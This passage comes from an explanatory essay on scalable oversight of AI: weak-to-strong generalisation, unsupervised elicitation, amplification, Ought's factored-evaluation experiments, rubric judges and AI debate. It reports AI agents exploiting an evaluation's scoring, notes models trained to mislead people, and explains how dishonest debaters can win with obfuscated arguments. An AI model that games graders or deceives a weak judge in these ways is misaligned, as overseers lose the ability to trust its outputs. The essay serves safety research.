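This argument is weaker for language models than for the SmartVault. In the SmartVault, the human simulator is complex because the reporter has to include a whole model of a person. A model trained on an enormous amount of human writing already contains much of what it needs to predict human judgements, so imitating them may add very little complexity. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* acknowledges that future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, and might simply do so when people train them. Simplicity could therefore favour either honest answers or imitation of human judgements.

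Some researchers hope that honesty will persist if a system acquires it early. One family of entries in the Alignment Research Center (ARC) contest proposed training a sequence of reporters for gradually stronger predictors, so that each honest reporter needs only a small adjustment to fit the next predictor. ARC relates this to a common view among machine learning researchers that staying honest takes smaller changes than becoming dishonest. But a predictor might develop a new way of making predictions that the reporter's existing translation doesn't cover. Adding a human simulator for the new part could then be easier than learning a second translation.

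There may also sometimes be no unique honest answer. A commenter on the *Reply* objects that ancient models predicted the positions of the stars without Newton's laws. If the planet model worked like those, it would have no law of gravity to reveal. In other cases the model may have information that human concepts don't cover. The *Introduction* gives the example of Alice, whose cough is caused by exotic nanobots that the people asking have no concept of. The answer "Alice is sick" would be correct but would leave out the most important part.

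Christiano and colleagues set such cases aside by counting an answer as a failure only if the question is about something plain, the answer is unambiguously wrong and the model has the information to answer correctly. The questions of whether the diamond is in the room and whether a new rail line will carry half as many passengers as its planners say meet this standard, though the question of whether Alice is happy may not. The objection reduces the number of questions on which honesty is well defined, but it leaves many important ones.

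### Weak teachers and strong students

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* tested the hope by using a small language model in place of the human judge. The OpenAI researchers trained the small model, the teacher, on correct answers and had it label new examples, some of them wrongly. They then trained a much stronger model, the student, on those labels. To see what the student could have achieved, they also trained a copy of it on the correct labels and called the result the ceiling. They measured success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

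PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time, the trained student 72% and the ceiling 80%. The student has gained 12 of a possible 20 points, so the PGR is 0.6. A student that copied its teacher perfectly, mistakes included, would have a PGR of 0.

In nearly every setting, students did better than their teachers. On 22 standard language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, the median recovery was about 25%, but it rose to nearly 80% when the researchers rewarded the student for being confident in its own answers even where the teacher disagreed. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of the gap with the smallest teachers, but sometimes more than 40% with teachers closer to their own size.

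The weakest results came from reward modelling, where the student had to predict which ChatGPT answers people preferred. Students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. This task most closely resembles ordinary training. The correct labels were people's preferences, so even a PGR of 1 would only have reproduced human judgement, along with any errors in it.

Students also learned some of their teachers' mistakes. When the teacher was much weaker, the student's accuracy often rose at first and then fell as it learned to imitate the teacher more closely. Stopping training at the peak helped, but finding the peak required knowing the correct answers, as with the AI-judged maths solutions.

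In these experiments, people knew the correct labels even when the teachers got them wrong, and the students' original training data probably included human discussions of many of the tasks. The results therefore show that a model can do better than a poor teacher, but not that it will report things nobody knows. The larger students were less likely to repeat their teachers' errors, but this may not hold with human teachers, because a language model has had far more opportunity to learn human errors.

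Goel and colleagues attribute part of the gain to complementary knowledge. They suggest that a student with 60% accuracy can learn from a teacher with 70% and end up at 75% because each has knowledge the other lacks. If so, a student that already shares its teacher's mistakes has less to gain, which is a concern when the student learned from human writing and the teacher is human.

In 2026, the AI company Anthropic got a much higher score by having AI agents do the research. According to its *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two Anthropic researchers spent seven days on four promising methods and reached a PGR of 0.23 with two small Qwen models on a set of chat data. A team of Claude agents then reached 0.97 in five more days, at a cost of about $18,000. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that there were nine agents, each with access to an evaluation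 server, and that the improvement later vanished in production. Anthropic also found that the agents exploited the scoring in ways it had not anticipated. The agents could tell which of their ideas worked only because a server could grade the results, and no server can grade answers to questions people cannot judge.

### Easy questions and hard ones

Research on easy-to-hard generalisation is closer to the original proposal. Researchers train a system with reliable labels that cover only easy questions, then test it on harder ones. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) used a probe, a simple formula that uses a model's internal activations to estimate whether a statement is true. They trained it on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger, then used it to judge solutions to maths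 word problems, among other tasks.

They cite earlier work in which probes trained on simple statements also worked on harder multiple-choice questions. In all these cases, "hard" means harder than the training questions. People can solve a word problem about boxes of pencils, so success on such problems does not show that a probe would detect a truth that people cannot recognise. Making the questions harder for the model is useful, but the two policies behave differently only on questions that are too hard for people.

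### Training without any human labels

If human labels encourage a model to imitate human judgement, developers could stop using them. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, do this with a method called internal coherence maximisation. (Wen also led the experiment in which training made models better at misleading people.) The method looks for a set of labels that support one another. Its score for a set of labels is

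U = α × Σ log P(each label | all the other labels) − number of contradictions

The first part is high when the model can easily guess each label from the others, and α sets its weight. The second part prevents trivial solutions such as calling everything true. In an example from the paper, two statements make opposite claims about whether lying or honesty is more harmless, and two more do the same for cheating on software tests and writing correct code. Labelling all four true creates two contradictions, while labelling the statements that favour honesty and correct code true and the other two false creates none and makes each label easier to guess from the others.

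The search typically starts from eight random labels. At each step the model labels one more example or reconsiders an old one, and the algorithm repairs any contradictions. It keeps changes that raise the score and occasionally accepts one that lowers the score, which helps the search escape from a bad start. The researchers then train the model on the resulting labels.

| Task | Labels used for comparison | Accuracy with those labels | Accuracy with the model's own labels |
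|---|---|---|---|
| Is this maths solution correct? | Correct answers | 78.1% | 77.0% |
| Is this answer true? (TruthfulQA) | Correct answers | 92.0% | 90.9% |
| Which response is more helpful and harmless? | One person's choice | 65.5% | 68.0% |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | Correct answers | 80.5% | 79.7% |

The last row comes closest to testing knowledge that people lack. Five annotators who saw both posts got only about 60% of these pairs right. The model could do much better, and the method elicited this ability without labels. But this is still a stand-in experiment, because the question has a plain answer in familiar terms, which the bloggers themselves supplied. The annotators' guesses were also little better than chance, so the model had no strong false belief of theirs to imitate.

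Wen and colleagues also used the method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. The assistant did as well on average as a version trained on Anthropic's human labels, with higher scores for chat and safety and lower scores for maths and code. These results show that the method can replace human labels in realistic training, but because the scores came from another reward model, they do not show that the assistant was truthful beyond what people could verify.

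The method fails when developers want the examples sorted in a way that is not obvious to the model. Wen and colleagues showed this by pretending to prefer poems that mention the sun. When they asked the model which poem was better, the resulting labels matched this preference no more often than random guesses would.

The method can fail on questions people cannot judge, because a false but widely held view can be just as coherent as the truth. Suppose the model labels 100 rail forecasts. When the labels follow the planners' mistaken beliefs, the model gives each label a probability of 0.9 based on the others. When they follow the truth, that probability is 0.8. The natural logarithms of these probabilities sum to about −10.5 for the planners' beliefs and −22.3 for the truth. If neither set of labels contains contradictions, the method selects the planners' beliefs because their sum is higher.

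*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical account of these methods. It treats the most coherent behaviour as the one with the shortest description, given what the model learned from its original training data. It argues that a pretrained model gives the best worst-case guarantee among the starting points available in practice. This helps to explain why coherence can improve accuracy, but it does not remove the danger, because where most of the training text repeats the same mistake, the mistake may have a shorter description than the correct answer.

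Canavan and colleagues tested for this kind of failure. In one experiment, methods had to label fact-checked statements by politicians and others according to factual accuracy. Most methods sorted the statements by political leaning instead, because that feature was more prominent to the model. In another, the prompt said that a character agreed with one of two maths solutions, chosen at random, and this also caused labelling errors. They also varied the share of correct or safe examples in the training data, since many real datasets contain few or no bad examples. A further test mixed maths solutions with political value judgements that have no objectively correct answer. A good method would have assigned high confidence to its labels for the maths and low confidence to those for the politics.

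No method handled these difficulties reliably, whether it used easy labels or none. Combining the two approaches, or pooling several sets of predictions, helped only partly. The models were versions of Llama 3.1, which is now old, and stronger models might do better. Canavan and colleagues knew all the correct answers, so they too were not testing knowledge that people lack. They also used those answers to interpret some of the unsupervised probes. Such a probe can separate statements into two groups without showing which group is true, so the researchers chose the interpretation that better matched the correct answers. Without those answers, someone would have to choose by judging the statements, which people cannot do on the questions that matter here.

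## Can a hard evaluation be broken into pieces that people can judge?

If developers cannot count on honesty carrying over from easy questions to hard ones, they can try to extend what people can judge. For example, a planner cannot tell by looking at a proposed rail line whether enough passengers will use it, but can compare the number of passengers on an existing line with the number its builders forecast, and other planners can do the same for other lines. Amplification builds the answer to a large question from many small answers like these.

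### How amplification works

The method needs a person, H, and a model, X. Christiano and colleagues write Amplify^H(X) for the person working with several copies of the model. Training repeats four steps:

1. The person reads a question and asks a subquestion whose answer would help.
2. A copy of the model answers it. The person reads the answer and asks the next subquestion, up to a fixed number.
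3. The person combines these answers into an answer to the original question.
4. The developers train the model to give that final answer directly, then start again with the improved model.

At first the model answers at random, so the person can only answer questions that need no help. The model learns to answer those, and the person can then use it for the simple parts of slightly harder questions. The model learns to answer these too, and the process continues with harder questions. This works as long as the person with several copies of the model does better than one copy alone. Even if ten coordinated copies do only 10% better than one, the model still has something to learn from. To save the person's time, the developers also train a second model to imitate how the person chooses subquestions and combines answers, and this second model produces the training data.

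To compare two transit designs, Christiano and colleagues suggest asking about usefulness, cost and risks. Judging usefulness requires a forecast of passenger numbers, which involves measuring current use, correcting the measurements and extrapolating the trend. Judging cost involves finding comparable projects and estimating how this one differs. Combining the answers takes value judgements, such as how much risk the city should accept, and the model is supposed to learn these from how the person combines the answers.

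This training approximates an ideal called HCH, short for "Humans consulting HCH". In HCH, a person answers a question with the help of other people, each of whom can consult further people in the same way. If everyone works for one day and asks ten subquestions, a tree with ten levels contains about 1.1 billion people. Nobody could run it, but a trained model might approximate its answers. The subquestions have to get easier further down the tree. If everyone passes the question on unchanged and repeats the answer they get back, nobody does any work and any answer is consistent with the definition.

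*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) calls this method imitative amplification when the model learns to copy the combined answers. Developers could also have the person and the copies score the model's answers, then train the model with those scores as its reward.

OpenAI states that the method assumes people can split a task into clear smaller parts and do the smallest parts themselves. In its computer network example, a person checking whether the network is safe could ask separately about the servers, the routers and interactions between attacks on them, and keep splitting these questions down to single lines of a log file. A person who forgot to ask about interactions could receive correct answers to everything else and still wrongly declare the network safe. The harder problem behind universality is whether every important question has a good split.

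### The 2018 experiments

Christiano and colleagues tested the training loop on five puzzles. In one, a table lists where each of 64 items moves to, and the question is where an item ends up after, say, 13 moves. The question can be split by asking where the item is after six moves, asking where six more moves lead from there, and looking up the last move in the table. The other puzzles were tracing a variable through a chain of definitions, adding up the values that match a pattern, finding the label of the group a point belongs to, and measuring the distance between two points in a network.

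A short program split the questions and combined the answers; no people took part. The model never saw the correct answers to the full questions. For comparison, the researchers also trained a model the ordinary way, on the correct answers. Amplification solved all five puzzles. It was at worst modestly slower than ordinary training and used about twice as much computation per question. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the program per puzzle, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers.

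The model learns from answers that depend on its own earlier answers, so early mistakes might have reinforced themselves and made the loop fail. The experiments show that this need not happen. But the puzzles satisfied both of OpenAI's assumptions by design, because the splitting rules were known to be correct and a lookup always answered the smallest questions correctly. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments did not test whether people can split interesting real questions.

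### Splitting the evaluation instead of the task

Ought set out to test the idea with people. It began with what it calls factored generation, in which people complete a task, such as listing all the nouns in a sentence, by splitting it up. In March 2019 it switched to factored evaluation, in which people split up the job of judging someone else's answers. In the noun example, they would judge whether "dog" or "cat" is the better answer.

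In a progress report that year, Ought gave several reasons. If experts or AI systems can already produce good answers, there is no point in rebuilding their abilities from small steps. Checking is often easier than producing, as with Sudoku. Splitting any interesting task also required enormous trees of subtasks. Ought could shrink them by letting experts answer whole branches and opponents choose which branches to examine, but that is already close to evaluation. Finally, a demonstration shows a model what to do but not how bad a near miss is, whereas a comparison provides a score.

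Ought's *Delegating open-ended cognitive work*, the talk in which Stuhlmüller discussed laser eye surgery, describes factored evaluation as effectively the same as amplification with reinforcement learning. The patient in that example cannot choose directly between the two experts' answers, so the choice has to be broken into a tree of smaller comparisons. The tree below extends the example with invented figures.

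| Question | Rival answers | How the judge decides |
|---|---|---|
| Should I have the surgery? | No, too risky / Yes, it pays for itself | Uses the answers below |
| Which factors matter? | Appearance, cost, complications / Fraud, cancer | Reads the ten most relevant Reddit posts |
| Is surgery cheaper than ten years of glasses? | No / Yes | Uses the next two answers |
| What do my glasses cost per year? | $150 / $600 | Checks the receipts |
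| What does the surgery cost? | $4,000 / $1,000 | Reads the clinic's price list |
| How common were lasting complications in the latest trial? | 1 in 100 / 1 in 10,000 | Reads the trial's results |

Suppose the posts discuss appearance, cost and complications, the receipts come to $150 a year, the clinic charges $4,000, and the trial reports complications in one patient in 100. Ten years of glasses cost $1,500, which is $2,500 less than surgery. Surgery is worthwhile only if the patient values the time it saves at $2,500 or more and accepts a 1% risk of complications. A patient who values that time at $1,000 should choose the first expert's answer, and the people in the tree can reach this conclusion without any of them being an eye surgeon.

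The expert who wins each question gets a reward, so an expert who defends a bad answer at the top has to win dishonestly further down, where the judge can check. But one mistake at the bottom can change the result. If the judge misreads the receipts and chooses $600, glasses appear to cost $6,000 and surgery appears to save $2,000. The tree also leaves out anything that nobody asks about, such as whether the patients in the trial had eyes like this patient's.

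### Ought's experiments with people

Ought's main experiment in 2019 used album reviews from the music magazine Pitchfork. The judge had to decide what a reviewer thought of an album but could read at most 650 characters (roughly 100 words) and never the whole review. Two experts who had read the review offered rival answers. One was honest, and the other tried to trick the judge with a plausible wrong answer. Both experts could quote the review but could not lie about a quotation or its position in the text.

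The judge could ask up to six questions before deciding. The experts gave rival answers to each of these too, and a different judge, also limited to 650 characters, chose between them and could ask further questions. If every judge asked all six, the first three levels below the top would contain 258 questions in total. One real tree of questions, which Ought calls an extreme example, had 42 subquestions and 195 assignments shared among 22 people. After more than two months, it still had not produced an answer to the original question.

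Ought then introduced a rule under which the two experts chose a single path through the tree to examine and accepted each other's answers everywhere else. This resembles debate, in which AI systems argue for rival answers and a judge picks the winner. Ought had hoped that people trying to win would find good ways to ask questions. Participants did find some, such as always asking the experts what procedure the judge should use to compare the answers, but many of their tactics suited only this game. Ought thought none of the strategies was sufficient on its own and concluded that a few people would have to work on them full time. It said it had not yet shown that factored evaluation worked reliably, even on album reviews.

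Ought's next experiment, reported in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), was much simpler and used film reviews by Roger Ebert. An expert read a review, made a claim about it that was very probably true or very probably false, and built an argument for the claim. The shallower version had one step, from quotations to the claim. The deeper version used quotations to support several subclaims, which then supported the claim. Another expert added quotations meant to rebut each step. Different judges then saw single steps and estimated how likely the conclusion was, given the evidence.

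The argument passed only if every step passed. To decide whether a step passed, Ought ranked the judges' estimates from lowest to highest and compared the one at a chosen position with a threshold. It analysed 49 arguments, with at least four judges for each step.

Without any argument, judges could not tell which claims were true. With the deeper arguments and the most favourable settings, the procedure accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and one of the 25 false ones. Under these settings, a step failed if roughly the most sceptical judge gave it less than a 23% chance, which in effect gave that judge a veto. The procedure was right about 69% of the claims, compared with 65% for one-step arguments, a difference too small to show that depth helped.

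Ought chose those settings after looking at the data. With a more ordinary setting (an estimate a quarter of the way up the line and a threshold of 50%), accuracy fell to 59%, and 40% of the claims the procedure accepted were false. Judges disagreed widely about the same step, so a small change in how Ought combined their estimates changed the result. Ought employees also supplied the arguments, and they were told to choose claims that suited arguments of this size.

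The mistakes show why small pieces can be hard to judge. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. Its supporting quotations called the characters "rich kids" and "slumming brats", which fits teenagers, but the reviewer meant immature people in their twenties. The evidence for that was too spread out across the review to fit in a 200-character rebuttal. In eight of the nine false claims that passed under the more ordinary setting, judges did not notice that some key evidence was missing. Experts cannot easily use a quotation to show that something is absent, so Ought proposed letting them explain their rebuttals in their own words. It had not tested this or the other remedies it proposed.

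Ought hoped to go on to deeper arguments and whole collections of books. But it had already ended its work on factored evaluation at the end of 2019 and moved on to Elicit, a tool that at first helped people make forecasts. Evans, one of the researchers, announced the results in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (2020). The researcher Wei Dai later commented on the post that the results did not seem very conclusive and asked what had happened to the promised follow-up.

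In 2022, Ought said that when an experiment failed, it had been hard to tell whether the method was at fault or the task was badly chosen. The findings had also seemed brittle and unlikely to hold up in real use. By then Elicit had become a research assistant that split questions about scientific papers into smaller ones. For example, it could split the question of whether a study was double-blind into whether the participants and the researchers were blinded, and eventually into whether a particular paragraph mentioned a placebo. In 2023, Ought turned Elicit into a separate company, transferred most of its staff there and expected to do very little itself for several years. The programme therefore ended without showing whether people could evaluate hard answers in this way.

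### How errors build up, and when voting helps

Accuracy fell with each level of splitting even on the 2018 puzzles, because a correct answer at one level required several correct answers at the level below. The losses could be much larger with human judges. Suppose each judge is right 95% of the time and a mistake anywhere in the tree makes the final answer wrong. The chance that all the decisions are right is 0.95^4, or 81%, in a tree of four decisions. It falls to 0.95^43, or about 11%, in a tree the size of Ought's unfinished one, which had 42 subquestions and the original question. These estimates are pessimistic, because some mistakes would not change the decision above them.

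Under Ought's rule that every step must pass, longer arguments lead to the rejection of more false claims, but also more true ones. Suppose judges accept a sound step 90% of the time and reject an unsound one 70% of the time. A true claim supported by five sound steps passes with probability 0.9^5, or 59%. A false claim with one unsound step and four sound ones passes with probability 0.3 × 0.9^4, or 20%. If both arguments have ten steps instead, the probabilities fall to 35% and 12%, so most true claims are rejected too. This fits Ought's best result, in which the procedure rejected nearly all the false claims and more than half of the true ones.

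A majority vote among several people can sharply reduce errors. If each of three judges is independently wrong with probability ε, the majority is wrong with probability 3ε² − 2ε³, or about 0.7% when ε is 5%. The gain depends on the judges making different mistakes. If 4% of the questions mislead every judge, and each judge independently errs on 1% of the rest, each judge is still wrong about 5% of the time, but the majority is wrong about 4% of the time.

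| Judges per decision | All 43 decisions right, if errors are independent | All 43 right, if most errors are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 11% |
| 3 | 73% | 17% |
| 5 | 95% | 17% |

Five judges who read only "slumming brats" will probably all think of teenagers, so a vote is unlikely to correct the mistake. Someone has to reword the question or give the judges more context. Voting also needs answers that people can count, which is easy when judges choose between two answers. If three people each write a different but reasonable transit plan, there is no majority, and they first have to agree on which plan is best.

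Errors in different parts of the tree may also be connected. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) considers a person who must use many pieces of research to decide whether an AI system is safe. Uncertainty about one piece can be linked to uncertainty about another, which makes it hard to combine the separate judgements into an overall verdict. In the rail example, ten forecasts from comparable lines provide little reassurance if all ten relied on the same faulty survey, even if a judge checks each one carefully. The paper adds that some parts of a hard question will remain matters of judgement on which experts disagree, such as how relevant an experiment is. It still considers splitting worthwhile if each part is easier to judge than the whole.

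### Splitting evaluation among language models

Language models can now do the work that Ought gave to people, at far lower cost. Much of the recent research concerns rubrics, which split an evaluation into criteria. *Prosa* (Malaquias et al., 2026) explains that rubrics are appealing because judging one criterion is simpler than giving an overall score, which requires weighing many things at once.

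*Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) introduces Recursive Rubric Decomposition, which breaks broad criteria into finer ones. The judge gives each criterion a 1 if the answer meets it and a 0 if not, and the score is the weighted sum

score = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + wₘgₘ

where g is the verdict on a criterion and w its weight. Suppose a rubric for rail plans gives 3 points for using passenger counts from comparable lines, 2 for a budget and 1 for a comparison with buses. A plan with the counts and the comparison scores 4 and beats one with the budget and the comparison, which scores 3. Malaquias et al. report that rubrics refined by this method made AI judges more accurate on several open-ended tasks.

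A judge can split either the answer or the reference into claims, and the choice affects what the judge notices. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, gave AI judges a question, an answer and a correct reference, and asked how well the reference supported the answer. Suppose the reference names four cities and the answer names only two of them. A judge that splits the answer finds both claims correct and may overlook the missing cities, while a judge that splits the reference looks for all four and finds only two.

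Zhang's results follow this pattern. On two datasets where completeness mattered, splitting the answer was less accurate than applying one overall rubric, for every judge tested. On one of them, splitting the reference was 12.5 to 21.3 percentage points more accurate than the overall rubric and used 28–29% more text. For questions about common misconceptions, where completeness matters less, splitting the answer did about as well as the overall rubric or better. But a question that people cannot judge has no reference to split, so an evaluator could only split the answer, the method that overlooked omissions. Ought's judges also had trouble noticing missing evidence.

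Other systems split the comparison of two answers into questions. *SESSE* (2026) has an AI judge decide, for each question, whether answer A is better, answer B is better, or the question does not apply. On RewardBench, a standard test of AI judges, capable judges did about as well with this method as when they reasoned about the answers as a whole. They did worse on reasoning and code, mainly because separate questions could not establish whether a program runs or a whole derivation holds. The method made it easier to see where judgements went wrong, but its questions came from an analysis of the judge's earlier mistakes, and finding those mistakes required examples with known answers.

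*From Structure to Validity* (2026) compares rubrics organised as trees with plain lists. The trees covered more of the criteria that a good rubric should contain, so splitting up the evaluation helped identify what to check. In a separate test, judges had to identify exactly which criteria an answer violated. Some worked down the tree, first selecting the branches that seemed to contain a problem and then checking the criteria there. They did no better than judges who received all the criteria in a list.

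In most of these tests, one AI judge could read everything and make a reasonable attempt at evaluating it, so splitting the evaluation had to improve on an already fairly good judge. Amplification is meant for cases where no single judge can do this, as in Ought's experiments, where no judge could read the whole review. The newer results are therefore better evidence about how to organise a checklist than about whether small judgements can substitute for understanding the whole when no judge understands it.

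## Can arguments between AI systems let a weaker judge pick the right answer?

Ought's judges had trouble noticing missing evidence, and its trees of questions grew too large for anyone to work through. In debate, a second AI system searches the first system's answer for gaps and weak steps, and is rewarded for defeating that answer.

### The game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, describe the simplest version:

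1. Two AI systems see a question.
2. Each gives an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A person reads the exchange and decides which system said the most useful true thing.
5. One system's gain is the other's loss.

Developers would train a model by having it debate itself. Once it has learned to open with answers that hold up against opposing arguments, they can use those answers without running a debate each time.

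Suppose two AI systems debate where the judge should go on holiday. One answers Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side has nothing left that would change the judge's mind. Each system uses only its strongest reply, so neither lists the beaches or the prices. A system that switches to Hawaii halfway through loses, because it has admitted that its first answer was not the best one.

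An exchange like this follows one path through a huge tree of possible arguments. Irving and colleagues use an example about counting primes to show why one path can be enough. Suppose the first debater claims there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are six. It must then say how many are in each half of the range, and the two numbers must add up to seven, so at least one is false. The second debater picks a false one, and they repeat the process on that half.

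| Range in dispute | First debater's claims | Second debater disputes |
|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | Four primes in 1–8, three in 9–16 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | One in 9–12, two in 13–16 | 13–16 |
| 13–16 | One in 13–14, one in 15–16 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 15 is prime, 16 is not | 15 |

The judge only has to do a few additions and notice that 15 is 3 × 5. Doubling the range adds one round, so a range of about a million numbers takes 20 rounds. If the first debater had given the correct count, the second would have had no wrong count to challenge in either half.

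Debate depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues treat this as a claim to test in each setting. In the counting game, it holds as long as the second debater knows which half is wrong.

### What a simple judge could settle in theory

Complexity theory classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. Irving and colleagues apply it to debate by replacing the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length.

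| What the judge sees | Problems it can settle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question | P | Putting a list in order |
| The question and one supporting argument | NP | A large Sudoku, with the grid filled in |
| A debate whose length can grow with the question | PSPACE | Who wins a game of Go with a turn limit? |

PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Mathematicians believe it is far larger than P or NP, but nobody has proved this. Debate can solve these problems because each turn adds a condition. With one argument, the answer is yes if some statement x satisfies the judge. In a debate, there must be a statement x such that for every reply y there is a statement z, and so on, until the judge says yes. Similarly, a novice can judge a game of Go between two experts by counting the score at the end.

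The result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. It also allows a judge program that is tailored to the problem and applies its rule without mistakes. Real judges are people with fixed abilities and biases. When debaters reveal part of a document or picture, they must also be unable to fake it. Irving and colleagues call the comparison an analogy and don't expect machine learning to solve everything in PSPACE.

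In one experiment, the judge was a program that had to recognise a handwritten digit from a few pixels. Debaters revealed the pixels one at a time and could not alter them. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four.

### A flaw that neither side can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates about physics problems in which people played both the honest and the dishonest debater. Dishonest debaters found many loopholes, and the researchers closed several of them. For example, a debater could make an ambiguous statement and later claim whichever meaning was more convenient. With AI debaters, the remedy is to save a copy of the system when it makes the statement and let the opponent question that copy, which has no record of the later debate.

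Debates about probabilities needed a different remedy. If an event has a 98% chance of happening, a dishonest debater who says 99.99% looks more accurate than an honest one 98% of the time. The researchers therefore scored probabilities with a rule that heavily penalizes confident mistakes. Under a logarithmic rule, the honest debater scores −0.10 on average and the dishonest one −0.18.

Researchers studying debate found no remedy for what they call obfuscated arguments. Suppose a dishonest debater presents an argument with 1,000 steps, one of which is wrong. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but neither knows where the mistake is, so the honest debater can only say that there must be one somewhere. A judge who checks one step at random has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the mistake, and a judge who checks 500 steps still misses it half the time.

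Now suppose an honest debater presents a sound argument of 1,000 steps, and the opponent falsely insists that it contains a mistake. The judge sees almost the same thing as when an argument does contain a hidden mistake. Every step that anyone checks is fine, and the debaters disagree about whether to trust the argument. If the judge accepts such arguments, dishonest debaters can win with obfuscation, but if the judge rejects them, honest debaters lose whenever the truth needs a long argument.

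Obfuscated arguments are not hard to construct. The dishonest debater picks a reasonable-sounding subclaim that would support the answer and has about a 50% chance of being true even if the answer is wrong. The debater assumes it is true, then repeats the process. After enough repetitions, the argument will probably contain several false assumptions, each of which sounds like something an honest person would say.

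A variation on the prime number game shows why the second debater can get stuck. The first debater claims that a very large number has no factors, and divides the possible factors into two ranges. A quick test can show that the number does have factors, so the claim must be false for at least one range. But the second debater would have to find a factor to know which one, and for some numbers nobody knows how to do that in a reasonable time. Barnes and Christiano think a judge could learn to distrust this trick. They were more worried that they could build obfuscated arguments for every physics question they had been studying. The honest arguments looked similar, and one had more than 20 parts when only one branch had reached a point the judge could check. Some honest arguments also required the judge to be at least 99% sure of individual steps, which is probably unreasonable to expect.

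Long arguments are less of a problem if they are robust, meaning that a few wrong steps would not change the conclusion. Suppose the conclusion of a 1,000-step argument can be wrong only if at least 100 steps are wrong. If it is wrong, checking 30 random steps finds a mistake about 96% of the time. But Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions have no argument that is either short enough or robust enough. Experts are often justified in being 90% confident because of experience or intuition that they cannot turn into steps a layperson can check. A model's forecast for a rail line might likewise depend on patterns in thousands of records. The model could write a long argument in the planners' terms, but its knowledge might not help it find a mistake in that argument.

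Barnes and Christiano conclude that when debaters have limited computing power, people can essentially trust only what those debaters could verify themselves, which is much less than PSPACE. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) assumes realistic debaters and proves that, for some problems, a debater with limited time can always do better by arguing for the right answer. But debaters have to write out the complete argument in a form that people can check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this argument can be far too long for an AI system to produce, even if the system's own computation is short. Debaters would then have to examine only parts of the argument, which makes obfuscation possible again.

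### Estimating instead of searching

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change what the second debater has to do. Instead of finding the mistake, it estimates how likely each part of the argument is to be true. The debate between the prover and this estimator goes as follows:

1. The prover gives a yes-or-no answer, and the estimator gives a probability that the correct answer is yes.
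2. The prover splits the question into subclaims that support its answer.
3. The estimator assigns probabilities to the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. The prover chooses one subclaim and says whether its probability is too high, too low or about right.
5. They continue with that subclaim until they reach one small enough for a person to judge.

When the prover says that a probability is too low, it gains the difference between that probability and the result if it is right, and loses the difference if it is wrong. The estimator's payoff is the reverse. Until the last round, the result comes from the estimator's own probabilities for the next level down, so the prover is looking for inconsistencies between the estimator's probabilities. In the last round, the result comes from a human judgement.

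In the 1,000-step argument, the estimator can say that exactly one step is wrong and that each step has a 0.1% chance of being the wrong one. The conclusion then has a probability of zero, although each step is 99.9% likely to be right. Suppose the prover picks a step and says that 99.9% is too low. It gains 0.001 in 999 cases out of 1,000 and loses 0.999 in the other, so its average gain is zero. To gain on average, the prover would have to know something about where the mistake is, so being unable to find the mistake no longer makes the estimator lose.

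Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that this works in general. For any prover strategy, some estimator with comparable computing power can keep the prover's average reward close to what its correct answers earn. However, each round can include only a few subclaims, because the bound on the estimator's computation includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims. This factor is 64 for two subclaims but about a billion for ten, so the debaters would have to split a 1,000-step argument over several rounds.

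An honest prover also has to be able to win, and this is where the stability condition comes in. Suppose each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most ε, in whatever combination does the most damage. The argument is ρ-stable if the conclusion then changes with probability at most

ρ × ε

Suppose 400 of 600 studies find that a drug works. Overturning 100 of the 400 at random removes the majority. Each positive study has a 1/4 chance of being overturned, while the conclusion is certain to change, so ρ is 4. If an argument has 1,000 steps that must all be right, a 0.1% chance of error in each step can make the conclusion certainly false, so ρ is 1,000.

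The protocol rejects the second kind of argument even when every step is correct, because it cannot distinguish the sound version from the flawed one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the safe way to fail, and argue that people should be suspicious of any conclusion that depends so precisely on many uncertain claims. A prover needs to find only one stable way of splitting a question, but some questions may have none. A passenger forecast supported by many independent comparisons might pass, but one that depends on a long chain of calculations probably would not.

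The main theorem in an earlier preprint had an error caused by the preprint's definition of stability. The July 2026 revision corrects this by using each subclaim's probability on its own instead of its probability given the others. The theorem still assumes that people judge the smallest claims correctly, and it describes the best strategies rather than those that training will find. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) adds that a debate can reach the correct verdict while the debaters present true evidence in a way that influences how the judge interprets it or what the judge decides later.

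### When the judge cannot see the evidence

Most of the early experiments used QuALITY, a set of difficult questions about long texts. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues had people debate the answers in one or two turns, and the judges did not become significantly more accurate.

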